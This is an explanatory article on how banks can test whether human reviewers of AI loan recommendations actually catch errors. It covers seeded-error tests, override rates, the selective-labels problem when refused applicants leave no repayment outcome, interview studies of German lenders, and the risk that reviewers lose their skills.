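The officer is still responsible for what she could have done. If she had 15 minutes, the authority to approve the loan and a letter in the file about the roadworks, and she refused the loan without opening the letter, the mistake was hers. The bank has to record what she could see, how long she had and what she was allowed to decide to tell this case apart from the one with 90 files.

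## How can a firm tell whether its human oversight works?

A firm can test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. It also needs to count how often they change correct recommendations. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easier to collect but reveals little by itself. Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, which makes their oversight harder to test.

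### Three banks with the same override rate

At each of three banks, a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20 of them, or 2%.

| Bank | Wrong recommendations | Overrides that were right | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Mediocre model, rubber-stamping | 50 | 1 | 68 |
| Poor model, careful but rushed reviewer | 200 | 20 | 180 |

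The rubber-stamping reviewer reads almost nothing and changes a few cases at random, which leaves the bank with more mistakes than the model made alone. The rushed reviewer is right every time she overrides, but the model makes far more mistakes than she can fix. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, advises against using a system this error-prone until its developers have repaired it.

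Changes in the override rate can still be a useful warning. If one officer's rate falls from 5% to 1% while her colleagues stay at 5% on similar cases, her manager should read some of her files. The Financial Stability Board's June draft similarly suggests investigating when people consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations unchanged, or when their overrides point to a systemic problem with the agent. A target for the override rate would be a mistake, because an officer can meet it by overriding at random.

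### Planting errors in the queue

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight under the EU's AI Act. One is for an auditor with a checklist to confirm that a reviewer has had training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer notices mistakes. The other is to watch reviewers at work and measure whether they detect errors and override them correctly.

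A seeded test checks whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations during ordinary work. The bank invents some applicants and gives each file a wrong recommendation with a known cause, such as an income counted twice. It mixes these files into the reviewers' queue and removes them before any money moves. The EDPS recommends running tests of this kind regularly and recording how accurately and quickly people respond, provided that the tests don't harm anyone or disrupt the reviewers' work.

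Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 100 planted errors. Her true catch rate is then probably between 13% and 29% (a 95% confidence interval). If her next 1,000 real cases contain 50 errors, she will miss about 40 of them, or between 36 and 43 across that range of catch rates.

The bank should also include invented files with correct recommendations. Otherwise, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. If a reviewer fixes 10 of 50 wrong recommendations but also overrides 2% of the 950 correct ones, she adds 19 errors, and the bank ends up with 59 wrong decisions instead of 50.

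Her review could still be worth paying for if the errors she catches are expensive. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those she catches and *b* the saving from each catch. Let *f* be the share of correct recommendations she wrongly overrides, *c* the cost of each of those and *r* the cost of reviewing a case. The average value of her review per case is

value = *edb* − (1 − *e*)*fc* − *r*

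If each error the reviewer catches saves the bank £2,000, each wrong override costs £500 and each review costs £5, she saves the bank a net £5,500 over the 1,000 cases. The bank would do better without her if she wrongly overrode more than about 3.2% of the correct recommendations.

### Why a test can flatter reviewers

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a bank reviewer with the same rates would catch 22 of the errors and object to 95 correct recommendations.

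The experts caught 55% of the largest errors and only 29% of the smallest. A bank that tests its reviewers by planting glaring mistakes will therefore overestimate how well they do. It can make the test more realistic by copying mistakes from past complaints and audits, although this leaves out mistakes that nobody ever found.

Reviewers may also notice a problem and do nothing about it. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when the AI was right. They weren't making decisions about customers, so this is only indirect evidence about overrides. But a bank should score a reviewer's final decision as well as the doubts she records.

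Another difficulty is that a test can change how hard people look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) asked an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to find errors seeded in AI-written briefs about company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. It also checked more when the researchers told it errors were more common.

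This was reasonable behaviour. The experiment counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so making nine lookups saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. According to the paper, the test provides no direct evidence about people, but a human reviewer who believes errors are rare has the same reason to skim. If a bank adds 100 cases with planted errors to 1,000 real cases, of which 5% are wrong, the share of wrong cases rises to nearly 14%. Reviewers who notice the increase may check more carefully than usual.

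Planting two errors a week avoids this, but the bank then needs a year to collect 100 results, and it shouldn't judge individual officers on many fewer. An officer who catches 4 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from 8% to 42%, so a bonus based on that score would mostly reward luck. Pooling the results of five officers gives a usable figure for the team.

### Refused borrowers leave no result

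A seeded test works when the bank knows the right answer, as it does when an income appears twice. It can't show whether a real applicant with an accurate file would repay, because the bank learns that only by making the loan.

Researchers use the term "selective-labels problem" for cases where past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have turned up for trial. A lender that wants to grade its officers' decisions has the same problem, because it can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

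| Recommender | Officer | What the bank learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Refuse | Approve | Whether the borrower repaid, and so whether the override was right |
| Approve | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

The bank can therefore grade overrides in only one direction, so rewarding officers for low default rates encourages them to refuse.

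The gap also affects tests of the model. Let *Y* be 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 if she repays, and let *μ*(*X*) be the chance of default that the model predicts from her file. The bank wants to know the average of (*Y* − *μ*(*X*))² over all applicants, but it can calculate this only for the ones it approved. A model can do well on the approved applicants and still be badly wrong about the people the bank turned away.

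Statisticians often correct for missing results by giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even if the records contain everything the officers knew. For example, if officers refuse everyone with a recent bankruptcy, there are no approved applicants with one to give extra weight to.

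### Ways to learn about refused borrowers

A lender has several ways to fill the gap, and the most informative is also the most expensive.

| Method | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a small random share of refused applicants | Extra defaults | Results can take years |
| Assign applications to officers at random | Specialists can't choose their cases | Compares officers only with each other |
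| Compare lenient officers with strict ones | Little beyond random assignment | Needs very large numbers |
| Treat cases on which officers consistently agree as settled | Very little | Officers may share the same prejudice |

A bank that refuses 5,000 applicants a year could lend to 100 of them, chosen at random. Suppose that, as with the bakery, it gains £4,000 on a good loan and loses £30,000 on a bad one. If 20 of the 100 default, the experiment costs £280,000, and the bank learns that the default rate among the people it refuses is probably between 13% and 29%. That whole range is above the break-even point of 11.8%, so its refusals were justified on average. Some groups of refused applicants could still be good risks, but the bank would need a larger sample to find them.

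Testing only the overrides is cheaper. The bank could pick a few applicants whom an officer refused against the model's recommendation and lend to them anyway. If the model is right that they have a 9% chance of default, the bank can expect to gain £940 on each loan. If the officer is right and the chance is 20%, the bank can expect to lose £2,800 on each. So the test is expensive only if the officer's judgement was good.

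Random approval can also harm borrowers, because a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. Consumer-credit law may forbid such a loan too. A bank would have to exclude from random approval any applicants who clearly couldn't afford the payments, and it would learn nothing about them.

A bank can compare its loan officers without making loans that nobody there thinks should be approved. In a hypothetical example, two officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applications. The strict officer approves 600, of which 36 default, and the lenient one approves 700, of which 49 default. Their default rates of 6% and 7% both look acceptable. But the lenient officer's 100 extra loans led to 13 extra defaults, a rate of 13%, and lost the bank £42,000.

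This reasoning assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves, plus some others. If the two prefer different kinds of borrower, the 13% figure means very little. Because of chance, the true default rate on the extra loans could also be anywhere from zero to about 30% with these numbers. Even with 10,000 applications per officer, the range would be roughly 7% to 19%, so a small lender would have to combine many years of records.

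*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between officers to train a model. The researchers took 10,459 approved home-loan applications with known results, assigned them at random to ten simulated bank officers, and hid the results for those the officers refused. One version of their method makes strong enough assumptions that the model's error can be calculated exactly. Another gives only a range of possible errors but tends to be more stable. Real officers may be less orderly than simulated ones, so a lender would have to check whether the assumptions hold for its own staff.

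De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing results. If experienced officers would all refuse a type of applicant, the bank treats that refusal as correct when it trains or tests a model. This makes sense for someone whose debts are ten times her income, but it is dangerous where officers agree out of habit, because the bank would train the model to repeat the habit.

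### What shapes a reviewer's influence

A low catch rate shows that oversight is failing but not why. *Crediting Humans*, a study that Züger and colleagues presented at the 2025 FAccT conference, is more useful for understanding the causes. After a roundtable with 13 experts, the researchers interviewed 19 people about German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Ten worked for lenders, and the others included staff from the credit agency SCHUFA and the financial regulator.

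The lenders' systems showed recommendations as traffic lights. Green meant the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red meant she should reject it. Yellow marked uncertain cases, which went to a risk analyst who could decide largely independently.

Züger and colleagues identified 14 influences on human oversight, seven on the people and seven in the system. Several affect how freely a reviewer can act, such as how much discretion she has and whether a single wrong override could damage her career. Others concern the information she receives, including the quality of the data and how the screen presents it.

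A less expected finding was that some staff understood the system poorly. Managers said it followed fixed rules, but some daily users called it AI, and even experts involved in lending sometimes overestimated what it could do. An adviser who wrongly believes the system has learned from millions of loans may be slow to question it.

The interviews also showed why a reviewer needs a way around the standard process. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. In another case, staff processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. The same freedom can hurt applicants, though. An adviser recalled colleagues turning down a sound business because another company in its sector had once defaulted.

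The researchers recommend that lenders appoint someone to oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved. That seems sensible, but they interviewed people rather than measuring decisions, so the study can't establish which of the 14 influences matters most. A bank could use seeded tests to study an influence on the list, for example by teaching half its reviewers how the recommender works and seeing whether they catch more planted errors than the other half. Langer and colleagues favour experiments like this but warn that they need specialist skills, that the results may not apply elsewhere, and that the tests may need repeating when the system or the staff change.

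The Financial Stability Board's draft also suggests performance measures that reward the quality of people's oversight decisions. That quality is hard to measure in lending because repayment records exist only for approved loans. A bank can partly fill this gap with blind second reviews, as it can for closed money-laundering alerts. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate and wants the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. Two officers can agree and both be wrong, so a bank should use these reviews alongside its seeded tests.

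### Do reviewers lose their skill?

An officer who rarely decides cases alone may gradually become worse at it. DIGIT reported in October 2026 that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance names workforce deskilling as a risk of AI. But the clearest measurements of deskilling come from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

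The evidence closest to finance is older and less precise. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had come to rely on software for routine work and lost skills without they or their managers noticing. This is a single case from accounting, not lending, but it suggests that a bank can't detect lost skill just by asking its officers. Liu found that experienced Chinese loan officers overreacted to bad news as much as newer ones, so long experience doesn't guarantee good judgement either, although the German lenders valued it highly.

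Practice cases can give a loan officer feedback in minutes that would normally take years. The bank gives her old loan files without the algorithm's score, asks her which borrowers defaulted, and then shows her the results. But the bank knows the results only for loans it made, so the exercise can teach her to spot bad borrowers among the applicants it approved but not good ones among those it refused. The EDPS recommends training exercises built around a system's known failures, which would cover mistakes that repayment records miss.

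The other remedy is to have officers make some current decisions unaided, as the EDPS recommends they do periodically. An officer who handles 2,000 files a year could write down her own estimate of the risk in one file out of 20 before seeing the score. At 15 extra minutes each, those 100 files would add 25 hours of work a year. She would still see the score before making the final decision, so applicants wouldn't suffer if her judgement had got worse.

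The advice is plausible but lacks evidence on how much practice is enough. A large lender could test this by giving the unaided files to some teams and not others, then comparing how many planted errors each team catches a year later.
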